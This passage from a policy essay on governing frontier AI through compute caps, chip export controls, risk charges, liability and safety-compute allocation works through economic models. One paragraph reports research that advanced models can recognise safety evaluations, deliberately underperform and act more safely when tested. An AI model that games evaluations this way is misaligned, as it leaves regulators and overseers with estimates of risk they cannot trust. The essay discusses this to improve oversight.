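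The two compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as expected, but neither beat the baseline even in the larger model. Unexpectedly, the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiment is weak evidence for the classification because it used only two model sizes and short training runs.

The stronger evidence comes from published results for larger models. Sanderson and colleagues use these results to estimate that the Transformer cut compute needs by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11. They estimate a factor of only about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary position embedding. Josephson, a co-author, suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

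Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They removed four later refinements from a modern Transformer and found that its error fell at almost the same rate with or without them as compute grew. The refinements therefore gave a modest, roughly fixed saving in compute. The researchers calculate that all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have cut compute needs only about twentyfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the trend among notable models in 2023. They warn that limits on compute could make methods that save more at larger scales harder to discover as well as less useful.

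Researchers short of compute can look for these methods by training models of several small sizes, measuring how fast the error falls, and projecting the trend to larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's faster improvement this way, although they already knew what they were looking for and had years of published advice on how to train Transformers. Josephson reports a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that developers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A cap would harm the search much less if it still allowed experiments of that size.

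### Chip export controls as a partial experiment

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) recounts that the US tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. The US later also required licences to export the H20, a chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market. The controls apply to chips above certain performance thresholds and to chipmaking equipment. They raise the price of compute in China and make it harder to obtain, but don't limit how many operations a Chinese developer may run.

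DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first round of controls. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand of them and reorganised the training work to make up for the slower connections. This is the clearest sign that a restriction affected the direction of research, because the engineers worked on the specific weakness it created. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was chip bans, not money.

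DeepSeek's total compute savings are harder to attribute to the controls. The company trained V3 with about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1, but some observers doubt its figures, and Meta may have been inefficient. DeepSeek also borrowed most of its methods, developing only five of the 17 that Barnett lists for V3. An American company had already published a way to train language models with low-precision arithmetic, another of the techniques that made V3 efficient.

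DeepSeek also needed a lot of compute to develop its own methods. In Barnett's catalogue, its mixture-of-experts design, compressed memory and version of multi-token prediction each took more than 10²³ FLOP to develop. DeepSeek could do this because the export controls left it with thousands of chips, and it could also build on compute-intensive research by companies that faced no controls. If a cap applied to every developer, nobody would be doing that research.

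In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms related to saving compute, such as model compression and efficient inference. They compared Chinese and American output through the end of 2025 and found that China's output of such papers rose relative to America's after the 2022 US export controls.

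This fits the idea that scarcity redirects research, but it can't show that scarcity was the cause. The comparison counts papers instead of measuring their share of all AI papers, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly. The data start in 2022, leaving only three quarters before the controls to check for an existing trend. Many of the search terms concern ways to run or adapt a finished model on modest hardware, which may do little to help train a more capable one.

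Chinese developers released prominent models in 2026 despite the gap in chips. Jin and colleagues point to Kimi K3, an open model from the start-up Moonshot. American policy also kept changing. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article that calls the latest chip policy incoherent and unenforceable.

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need a comparison group of similar developers who faced no controls, and would need to know how much compute each group lost. The European carbon market had such a comparison group because its rules about plant size left similar firms outside the system. The chip controls cover all of China, so there are no unaffected Chinese developers to compare. American developers are a poor substitute because they differ from Chinese ones in funding, staff, data and willingness to publish, and because they can adopt Chinese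 methods as soon as those methods appear.

The amount of compute lost is just as uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls themselves include no way to detect chips diverted through other countries, or to stop restricted buyers from renting cloud services or combining many weaker chips. Chinese companies have become more secretive about their largest systems, and the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of China's estimated AI computing performance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore still lists it as an open question whether the controls have accelerated algorithmic progress.

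### Do developers already search hard enough?

A cap can add little to the search for better algorithms if developers already pursue every promising saving. Chips are expensive, and a better algorithm lets a company train a more capable model with the chips it has. Josephson quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that every leading company regularly finds small savings of about 1.2×, sometimes finds savings of 2×, and very occasionally finds savings of 10×. On this view, it is unclear why researchers would have left large savings undiscovered until a cap was imposed.

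A compute cap may change which methods researchers look for. A team preparing for a training run with twice as much compute needs methods that work well at twice the size. A team that expects no more compute can also use methods that stop helping in larger models. Barnett expects a cap to shift research toward methods that work at the current size, whether or not they work in larger models, as do Sanderson and colleagues. Most of these methods would be of little use if the cap later ended, but any that did work in larger models would make the first models trained after the cap more capable than they would otherwise have been.

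The algorithms that save the most compute could also take little compute to find. If a method needs only a tenth of the usual compute, researchers can test it with that much, unless its advantage appears only in large models. A moderate cap is therefore less likely to prevent such discoveries. But any well-funded laboratory could have made them already, so it is also less likely that many remain.

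It depends largely on what the cap covers. All 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, since the most compute-intensive took only 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. Such a limit would keep researchers from seeing advantages that appear only in larger models, but would otherwise hardly restrict the search. A tight cap on all of a developer's compute would probably slow the search, because researchers would have to run fewer experiments just as recent methods seem to need larger ones. No study has measured whether the shift towards efficiency would make up for that loss.

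### A cap and tax on research compute

A government that wanted to slow algorithmic progress could instead regulate research compute directly. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes three restrictions:

- an annual cap on the compute that each company uses for research and development
- a tax on research compute below the cap, at a rate that rises as a company approaches it, with no tax on small users
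- a separate cap on single training runs, so that a company can't spend its whole allowance on one model

Calero targets research because a final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research and development compute. That estimate comes mainly from one company in one year. The caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a system its developers cannot control, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually as society adapts. As algorithms improve, companies would be willing to pay more tax for the same compute. Some capability would therefore reach the market gradually instead of all at once when the restrictions ended. But the tax would hold companies back less each year unless the government raised it.

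The cap would work best if compute and researchers were poor substitutes for each other. If σ were 2.58, a company could offset much of the cap's effect by hiring researchers, as in the table above. It could also use methods developed elsewhere. Academic researchers, many of whom would pay no tax under this plan, produced seven of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue. Calero acknowledges that companies would also learn from each other's research, and that a cap on each company would restrain the leaders while others caught up.

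A cap on research compute would be harder to enforce than a cap on training runs, because research consists of many small jobs. Calero would count all compute a company controls if the results help its research, including failed experiments. A regulator could check the total by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from all the compute the company owns, but a company might then label research as serving customers. It might also split into several companies to get several allowances.

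Calero proposes no exemption for safety experiments, most of which would count as research under this definition. Suppose a chip-hour rents for $2 and a company at its cap could earn $5 by using that hour for capability research. Without the cap, the company could rent another hour for safety work for $2, but at the cap it has to give up $5 in revenue. Under the tax, the last experiments of the year would bear the highest rate, so a company would have reason to drop the experiments with the least commercial value first. An exemption would avoid this but would be easy to abuse, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its sales.

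The plan does reward safety research in one way. A company could get a higher cap if the regulator approved its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the company can manage the risks of faster progress. If the normal cap were 100 units of compute and approval added 20, a company that used 5 units on the necessary experiments would gain 15 for other research. It would gain nothing from safety experiments that did not affect the regulator's decision, even if they greatly reduced the danger.

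This matters because the plan is meant to give researchers more time in what Calero calls a critical window, when AI systems are advanced enough for useful safety experiments but not yet very dangerous. If the restrictions doubled that window's length but halved the number of safety experiments each year, researchers would have twice as long to think about the results but would run no more experiments in total.

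## Would a price on risk make developers invest in safety?

Calero's research cap would reward only the safety experiments that help a company win a regulator's approval, whereas a risk price would reward any work that lowers a system's expected harm, because it would also lower the developer's bill. But a developer can also lower the bill by building a weaker system, and a developer with a good safety method can afford to build a stronger one. Whether the public ends up safer depends on these responses and on how well the regulator can estimate harm.

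### The incentives in a simple model

Suppose a system's expected harm, in dollars per year, is:

R = r × E × e^(−S)

Here E is capability, S is the amount of safety work in the system, and r is the harm per unit of capability without any safety work. (R had a different meaning in the compute cap model.) The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a relationship for AI. Each unit of S cuts expected harm to 37% of its previous level, so halving the harm takes about 0.69 units.

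The developer pays τ × R, where R is the expected annual harm in dollars and τ is the charge per dollar of expected harm. At a given capability, the marginal reward for safety work is also τ × R, so it shrinks as expected harm falls. If R is $1 billion and τ is 1, work that lowers expected harm by 1% saves the developer $10 million a year. Once R has fallen to $100 million, lowering it by another 1% saves only $1 million a year.

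The charge also makes capability less profitable. If V(E) is the developer's revenue, one more unit of capability earns V′(E) and adds τ × R / E to the bill, so the net reward is:

V′(E) − τ × R / E

A developer can therefore respond without any research, by building less.

### Why a safer method can leave total risk unchanged

Suppose capability earns v × ln(E) and costs nothing to build. The developer raises E until the next unit earns no more than it adds to the charge:

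v / E = τ × r × e^(−S)

Multiplying both sides by E gives v = τ × R, so R = v / τ. The developer's final level of expected harm does not depend on how safe its methods are.

Suppose v is $1 billion, τ is 1, and the harm per unit of capability, after existing safety work, is $10 million. The developer chooses a capability of 100, and expected harm is $1 billion a year. It then invents a method that halves the harm per unit, so it doubles capability to 200. Expected harm is again $1 billion a year, so the public is no safer. The developer pays the same charge and earns $693 million more.

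A binding limit on capability would prevent this rebound. If the developer could not go above 100, the same invention would cut expected harm to $500 million. But the limit alone would give the developer no reason to make the invention, because its revenue would stay the same and it would have no charge to reduce. With both the limit and the charge, the developer would save $500 million a year in charges, and expected harm would still halve. The limit has to apply to capability itself, because developers under a compute cap can raise capability with better algorithms.

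The size of the rebound depends on how quickly extra capability loses value. The table applies the three revenue functions from the compute-cap model. The last column shows how the marginal reward for safety work, τ × R, changes if the government doubles the charge and nobody invents anything.

| Revenue function | Capability after the invention | Expected harm after the invention | Reward for safety if the charge doubles instead |
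|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of E | 4 times | 2 times | Halves |
| Logarithm of E | 2 times | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A fixed maximum minus 1/E | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |
| Any of these, with capability held fixed | Unchanged | Halves | Doubles |

In the first row, a safety invention makes each unit of capability half as dangerous, but the developer builds four times as much, so expected harm doubles. The last column shows that a higher charge does not always increase the reward for safety. In the logarithmic case, doubling the charge halves the developer's capability and expected harm, so the total it pays stays the same and a further 1% reduction in risk is worth no more to it.

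These results are extreme because capability costs nothing in the model. Suppose each unit of capability costs $10 million a year in chips and electricity. Without a charge, the developer with logarithmic revenue chooses a capability of 100, expected harm is $1 billion, and the rule gives no reward for safety work. When τ is 1, capability falls to 50, expected harm falls to $500 million, and the marginal reward for safety is $500 million. The invention then raises capability by a third and cuts expected harm by a third. Raising τ to 10 before the invention would increase the marginal reward to about $909 million, but no charge could raise it above v, which is $1 billion.

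Compute is one of a developer's largest costs, so AI would probably have a weaker rebound than the table suggests. But the market for AI is growing. In the simple logarithmic case, doubling v under a fixed charge doubles expected harm, even without any new inventions.

The rebound is not necessarily a failure. The developer adds capability only when its value to users exceeds the extra expected harm, provided that τ is 1, the regulator's estimate is right, and revenue reflects the value of AI to its users. Most economists would accept that result for harms that money can compensate, but it is harder to accept for a catastrophe that could kill millions of people. To keep the probability of catastrophe below some level, a government must set a quantity limit or keep adjusting the price until developers stay below that level.

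### Permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes a way to put a price on risk, modeled on carbon markets. A regulator would cap the compute used for high-stakes training runs in each period, and developers would need tradable permits for these runs. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier, so a developer with stronger safeguards and lower misuse risk would need fewer permits for the same compute.

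For example, suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, the multiplier is 2, and a permit costs $1 million. The developer needs 200 permits. If safety work lowers the multiplier to 1.5, the developer needs only 150 and saves $50 million. This saving is a direct financial reward for safety work, which a plain compute cap doesn't offer.

But an algorithm that achieves the same capability with half the compute would also cut the run from 100 units to 50. Unless the evaluators doubled the multiplier, the developer would need half as many permits for an equally dangerous system. The multiplier should therefore rise with algorithmic efficiency and fall with safety. If it reflected only safeguards, the permit would be partly a price on risk and partly a price on compute.

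Permits would limit the rebound by capping industry-wide risk-weighted compute. If every developer halved its multiplier, the same number of permits would cover twice as much compute, but total estimated risk could not rise. This holds even in the square-root case, where a fixed charge lets expected harm double. The disadvantage, as with pollution permits, is that late adopters of a safety method would usually gain less.

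Christoph argues that compute is easy to regulate because cloud providers already measure and bill for it. They do measure chip-hours, but the multiplier depends on evaluators' judgement. He acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split their work to stay below a threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance. His plan uses random audits and escalating penalties, and he compares it to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans. Those rules are also hard to measure against and open to gaming, and he argues that an imperfect price is still better than none.

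A government could also tax risk without creating a market. How much such a tax rewards safety depends on how the government calculates it. A flat fee on every powerful model would discourage building such models but wouldn't reward making them safer. A fee that differed between three risk classes would reward only improvements that moved a model into a lower class. A fee proportional to expected harm would reward every improvement.

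According to Faivre and Cen, one advantage of taxes is that they can apply to measurable activities even while people disagree about how to define AI. A tax on electricity has this advantage because utilities already meter it, but a tax on risk would need a new way to measure risk. The revenue could pay the specialists who estimate the risk. Faivre and Cen think taxes may not suit some harms, such as lost privacy and discrimination, because these harms violate people's rights.

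### Liability, insurance and losses nobody can pay

Liability sets a price after the harm happens. If a court makes the developer pay for all the damage its system causes, the developer has a reason to prevent that damage, and no regulator has to estimate its probability beforehand. Liability also covers dangers that the developer knows about and the regulator has missed.

But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer of the system with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage could pay at most $50 billion, its expected liability would be $5 million a year, although the expected harm is $100 million. A method that halves the probability of the catastrophe would save the developer $2.5 million a year, instead of the $50 million it would save if it could pay for all the damage. A method that halves the damage to $500 billion would save the developer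 nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

Insurance can turn this future liability into a yearly payment. An insurer has a reason to inspect the developer and charge less to cover a safer system, because it expects to pay fewer claims on it. But the policy limit restricts that incentive too. At the same odds, a $10 billion policy has expected payouts of $1 million a year, a hundredth of the expected harm. A law could require more cover, but a loss of $1 trillion could bankrupt the insurers as well. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

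Governments can avoid the bankruptcy problem by charging developers before deployment. Many AI developers could pay $100 million a year, while few companies could pay $1 trillion after a disaster. Under a yearly charge, a developer saves as much by halving the damage a disaster would cause as by halving its probability. However, the government has to estimate the risk.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. In the model, companies in different industries choose between two technologies, and a fixed number of scientists divide their effort between improving the two. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, but people can learn this only by using it. Gans prefers liability to a Pigouvian tax because liability makes companies consider harm that might occur as well as harm that is already clear.

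He also finds that a government may do better to put more scientists on the leading technology than to support its rival, because further improvements can make the leading technology worth using even if it proves harmful. Suppose each improvement makes it worth 10 more, and it turns out to do harm worth 15. Society should abandon it after one improvement, when it is worth 10, but gains from using it after two, when it is worth 20.

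This argument relies on the harm staying at 15 while the technology improves. In the risk-price model, harm grows with capability. If harm were always 1.5 times the technology's value, a second improvement would raise its value to 20 and its harm to 30, so society would lose even more. Gans's result is therefore a weak argument for more capability research when the danger comes from greater capability.

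His assumption about learning also fits common harms better than rare catastrophes. In his model, if a technology has a one-in-two chance of being harmful and half the economy uses it without any sign of harm, that chance falls to one in three. Such experience would reveal much less about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten years without one is about 99.9% if the yearly risk is one in ten thousand and about 99% if it is one in a thousand, so ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help an insurer or a regulator tell which risk it faced.

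### When developers think the danger is small

Even a company that can pay for all the damage may invest too little in safety if it believes the damage won't happen. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the public about its system's risks. The developer can first release the system to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is, and then decide whether to release it to everybody.

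A tax equal to the damage that occurs leads the developer to make the best choices for society only when the developer and the public agree about the risk. Suppose the regulator expects $100 million of harm a year, the developer expects $10 million, and the system would earn $40 million. A developer that pays only for actual damage expects to make $30 million and releases the system. The same optimism weakens its incentive to do safety work, because a method that halves the risk seems to save it $5 million instead of $50 million.

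A charge based on the regulator's estimate, payable before release, would stop the developer in this example. Guerreiro and colleagues confirm that such taxes can lead to the right decision about full release. Getting the right decision about testing is harder. An optimistic developer expects a trial to show that its system is safe, so it values the trial more than the public does and exposes too many people to it.

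A regulator that knew what each developer believed could correct this with a tax that charged optimists more. But developers would then claim to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would have to suit the average developer, so some trials would be too large and others too small. Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend that the regulator limit the size of the trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. This produces the best outcome in their model, even when the developer can't pay for all the damage.

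Their argument is only against a constant tax per user. They note that a tax could have the same effect as their rules if it took all of a developer's revenue whenever the trial was the wrong size. They also assume that the regulator acts on society's beliefs and learns the results of the trial. A regulator that was wrong about the danger could approve a harmful system or block a safe one.

More importantly for research, the developer in the model can't make its system safer. It can only learn how dangerous the system is and decide how many people may use it. The model therefore doesn't show that a price on risk would fail to encourage safety research. An approval rule could also encourage such research, but only until the system passed. A regulator could use both, requiring approval to stop the worst releases and charging for risk to reward further safety improvements in approved systems.

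For uncertain technologies, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends combining a fixed tax for starting risky research with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. Below the limit, a developer pays no additional tax for further experiments, so the tax does not distort its decision about whether to stop if it discovers a danger. But a fixed tax does not reward safety work, because the developer pays the same amount whether its experiments are careful or reckless.

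### Which company should pay

A risk charge could apply to the company that builds a general-purpose model or to the companies that adapt it for their customers. The market already gives both some reason to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells several competing firms access to a language model. The firms bear the cost of mistakes, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model.

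In this model, the provider may still invest too little, because it has to negotiate its fee with each firm and does not collect the full value of its safety work. Making the provider liable gives similar results. Tsoy considers only small mistakes that more training data can reduce. For catastrophes, the market incentive is weaker, because most victims would have no contract with the provider or the firms.

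A minimum safety standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer that does the first part of the safety work and a specialist that adds more. It shows that a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe.

A small example with their formulas shows how this happens. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally. A company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2. If the law requires the specialist to deliver a level of 1.8, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 1.8 units. The developer earns 3.6 this way, compared with 3 if it keeps adding 1 unit,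 so the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

In the same example, a charge avoids this problem. If the specialist pays 1 for each unit its product falls below some high level of safety, it adds 1.5 units of safety instead of 1. The developer still adds 1, because its own work still raises the final level of safety and, with it, the developer's revenue. Safety therefore rises to 2.5, provided the charge does not drive the specialist out of the market. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies also avoid the problem and can leave both better off.

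For catastrophic risk, the general-purpose developer would have to pay at least part of the charge, because it decides how capable the model is. A specialist can restrict its own product but can't control how other companies use the same model.

### What happens when the tests are wrong

The charge depends on estimated harm, so developers profit from lowering the estimate whether or not actual harm falls. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that a limit on estimated risk could encourage artificially low estimates, and a charge would give developers the same incentive. Koessler and colleagues also call current AI risk estimates highly unreliable. Other industries do use numerical risk limits. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, Koessler and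 colleagues would rely mainly on limits on what models can do, and use risk estimates to help set them.

Suppose the developer in the logarithmic model finds a training method that halves the harm its tests detect but leaves the actual harm per unit of capability unchanged. Its charge per unit of capability halves, so it doubles its capability. This rebound raises the actual expected harm from $1 billion to $2 billion, while the regulator's estimate stays at $1 billion. Under a fixed limit on capability, the same method would leave actual harm unchanged.

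But the trick could then displace real safety work. Suppose capability is fixed, the charge is $1 billion a year, and a genuine safety method would halve expected harm for $400 million a year. The developer would adopt the method because it would cut the charge by $500 million. If the trick has already halved the charge, the method would save only $250 million, which is less than it costs.

A developer may lower the risk estimate without meaning to. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that advanced models can recognise some safety evaluations and deliberately perform below their ability. Such a model could also behave more safely during an evaluation than in ordinary use. If a developer keeps the training methods that lead to the best test results, it might unknowingly select for this behaviour. A charge based on those results would give it a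 financial reason to keep using those methods.

Independent assessors could run the tests instead. They have less reason to favour the developer, especially if the regulator chooses and pays them. They could keep some tests secret, make tests resemble ordinary use, and compare the results with what happens after release. These measures would make it harder to train a model specifically for the tests, but would not prevent this if the model could still tell a test from ordinary use.

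Assessors also need enough access to look for hidden problems. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend testing a model and weighting each hour by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internal workings gets full weight for access, while an hour with only an ordinary user's access gets a fifth of that. If the testers are equally independent, 1,000 hours with ordinary access therefore count as much as 200 hours with full access. Mehta presents these weights as placeholders, not measurements.

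His plan sets operating rules instead of a charge, and it covers systems that AI companies use internally. A company whose model has had little testing would have to take more precautions, such as extra audits or tighter limits on the tools the model may use. A risk price could similarly include a premium for uncertainty, so a developer would pay more for a new model at first and less if thorough tests found little danger.

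In the logarithmic model, such a premium may need to be large. If the regulator underestimates harm by a factor of ten, the developer builds until actual harm is ten times the intended level. If the regulator overestimates it by the same factor, actual harm is a tenth of that level. When both errors are equally likely, actual harm averages about five times the intended level, so the regulator would have to multiply every charge by about five to bring the average back to that level.

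A premium would give developers a reason to invest in better tests, which are themselves valuable safety research. But if the premium fell with the number of hours of testing, it would reward long tests even when the testers learned nothing new. Mehta therefore suggests discounting hours spent on weaknesses that other testers have already examined. A regulator could also lower the premium only when a test narrowed the range of plausible harm, and raise it when a test revealed a new danger.

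## Does scarcer compute leave more or less safety?

Safety research often needs the same chips as an AI company's other work. A general compute tax makes safety experiments more expensive, and a cap on all compute makes them compete with capability research and customers for a fixed allowance. But either rule also slows capability growth, which may leave less danger for safety research to address. The public is safer only if slower capability growth reduces risk by more than the loss of safety research increases it.

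Some safety work takes much more compute than other safety work. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, some research agendas need large amounts, either for experiments before a model runs or for monitoring it while it runs. Tests for dangerous capabilities need far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that required tests would cost about $25 million for a training run that costs at least $25 billion. A tax or cap would hardly affect those tests, but it could hold back research that requires training or running large models many times.

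### A race with one scarce input

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete for a prize and buy a single input, compute. Each developer decides how much to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance, meaning the capability of its system. Two production functions describe what it gets:

- p = B × Xₚ^β
- s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

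The symbols have these meanings:

- Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute that the developer uses for performance and for safety.
- p is performance.
- s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. Odds of 4 mean an 80% chance of avoiding one.
- A and B are the developer's productivity in safety work and in performance work.
- α is the percentage by which s rises when safety compute rises by 1%, and β is the same figure for performance.
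- θ is the percentage by which s falls when performance rises by 1% and safety compute stays the same.

A high θ means more capable systems are much harder to make safe. θ can be negative if only safe systems perform well, as might be true of self-driving cars.

A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner collects the prize only if no disaster happens, and a disaster harms every developer. Each developer therefore has some reason to care about safety, but it can also improve its chance of winning by moving compute from safety to performance.

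Putting the first function into the second gives:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Reducing both uses by the same proportion therefore raises these odds if θβ is larger than α. This is the basis of the paper's main result that, for identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

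Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. The dividing line is then θ = 1. Suppose also that the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If θ is 0.5, halving both uses of compute multiplies those odds by about 0.84, and the chance falls to 77%. If θ is 2, the same cut multiplies the odds by about 1.41, and the chance rises to 85%.

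These figures describe only production, and real developers might not cut both uses equally. Jensen and colleagues calculated numerically what competing developers would choose, and they checked their claims at a finite number of parameter values instead of proving them. An example solved from their equations shows how much the choice matters. Two identical developers each add their own risk, A is 10, B is 1, the prize is worth 1, and each developer loses 1 in a disaster. When the price of a unit of compute rises from 1 to 2, both developers buy roughly half as much.

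If θ is 0.5, each developer raises the safety share of its compute from 61% to 65%, so its odds of avoiding disaster fall by 11% instead of the 16% they would fall if the share stayed fixed. If θ is 2, each developer lowers the share from 29% to 24%, so the odds rise by 17% instead of 41%. Developers shift compute toward safety when disaster becomes more likely and away from it when disaster becomes less likely, which reduces the effect of the price but doesn't reverse it.

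Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risk. It could be high if more capable systems are better at evading oversight, or low if they are good at helping with safety research. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with compute on some benchmarks, and that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they grow. These tests cover everyday behaviour and provide little evidence about how much harder it becomes to control a system as its performance rises.

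### How better algorithms change the result

The model keeps B fixed, but developers short of compute look for better algorithms. In the production functions, doubling the algorithmic efficiency of performance work has the same effect as doubling its compute. The table continues the example with α and β at 0.5 and shows the factor by which each change multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster.

| Change | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
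|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both uses of compute | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Halve only performance compute | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Halve both, then double the algorithmic efficiency of performance work | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the last row, better algorithms have brought performance back to its original level, but safety research still has half its original compute. The odds are therefore 29% lower than at the start for any value of θ. If efficiency doubles every nine months, a cap that made systems safer at first could make them less safe within a year.

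The loss disappears if safety methods improve at the same rate. A better training algorithm might help, because it also lets safety researchers train their test models with less compute. The long-run effect depends on whether a shortage of compute speeds up progress in safety methods as much as it speeds up progress in capability, and no study has measured that.

### Cheaper compute for one developer

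A government could also make compute cheaper for some developers than for others, for example by subsidising their cloud services. Jensen and colleagues find that a small discount for one of two identical developers can lower safety when θ isn't too low. A very large discount raises safety, because the other developer becomes practically unable to compete and the favoured one can stop worrying about the race and use its cheap compute for safety. As the favoured developer's compute price approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%.

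That result assumes that developers want performance only to win a fixed prize. A company that also wanted a more capable system for its own sake, or wanted one sooner, would keep using cheap compute to build it. The policy also amounts to choosing a monopolist.

With a moderate discount, which developer the government should help depends on θ. When each developer adds its own risk and θ is low, it is safer to help the less productive one, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners on safety. When θ is high, it is better to help the more productive one, because its larger lead reduces the pressure to race. But in the paper's high-θ example, where the discount halves the price, giving no discount is safer still.

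Giving a discount to the most careful developer can make a disaster more likely. When only the winner can cause a disaster, a discount for the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve reduces the risk if the two developers disagree strongly enough, but often increases it if they disagree only moderately. If "careful" instead means expecting a disaster to be worse, giving the discount to the less careful developer is often safer, because the more careful one won't sacrifice much safety to keep up with a subsidised rival, while the less careful one might.

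### Moving compute into safety research

Jensen and colleagues leave out customers, who use much of a real developer's compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants more compute to go to safety research and has to decide whether to take it from capability research, customers or both.

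The model covers a "takeoff period", from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability research starts with 50% of the compute, customers with 45% and safety research with 5%. With those shares, the period lasts 18 months and total compute doubles every six months. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the chance of catastrophe (a loss of human control over AI) in every later month. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

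If the compute comes from customers, capability stays on schedule and customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also exposes people to already dangerous systems for longer. On balance, a percentage point taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

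Taking safety compute from capability research may also deprive customers of more service than taking it from them directly, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research releases when the takeoff period ends. The second loss depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Gan's funding threshold is the customer share of compute after the takeoff period at which both sources remove equal hazard per unit of service lost. In the baseline, it is 63.5%. If customers could use 95% of the compute by then, a delay would deprive them of a lot of service, so taking compute from customers now would lose less service for the same reduction in hazard. If their share stayed at 45%, taking it from capability research would lose less. The threshold is not a target for safety spending.

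Gan then lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and leaves capability research at 50%. A constant safety share of about 15% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls further, to 51%, if safety starts with more than a third of compute and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Starting high helps because early safety work protects every later month, and because customers lose less at the start, when there is less compute and the models are weaker. If the starting probability is 25%, the same kind of schedule lowers it to 14%.

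All of these results depend on judgments about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from AI Futures Project's worked example, as does the judgment that strict safety rules would cut the 75% to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If the pause instead cut the probability to 30% or 50%, the best schedule would leave it at 43% or 58%, respectively, rather than 51%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one variant where it continues, a constant safety share with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

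The funding threshold also depends on how quickly extra service loses value. If value grows with the square root of service, the threshold is 64%. When capability research starts with more than that share of compute, taking compute from research loses less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users. If value instead grows with the fourth root of service, the threshold rises to 240%, which means that the compute should always come from research.

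### Halving all compute in the same model

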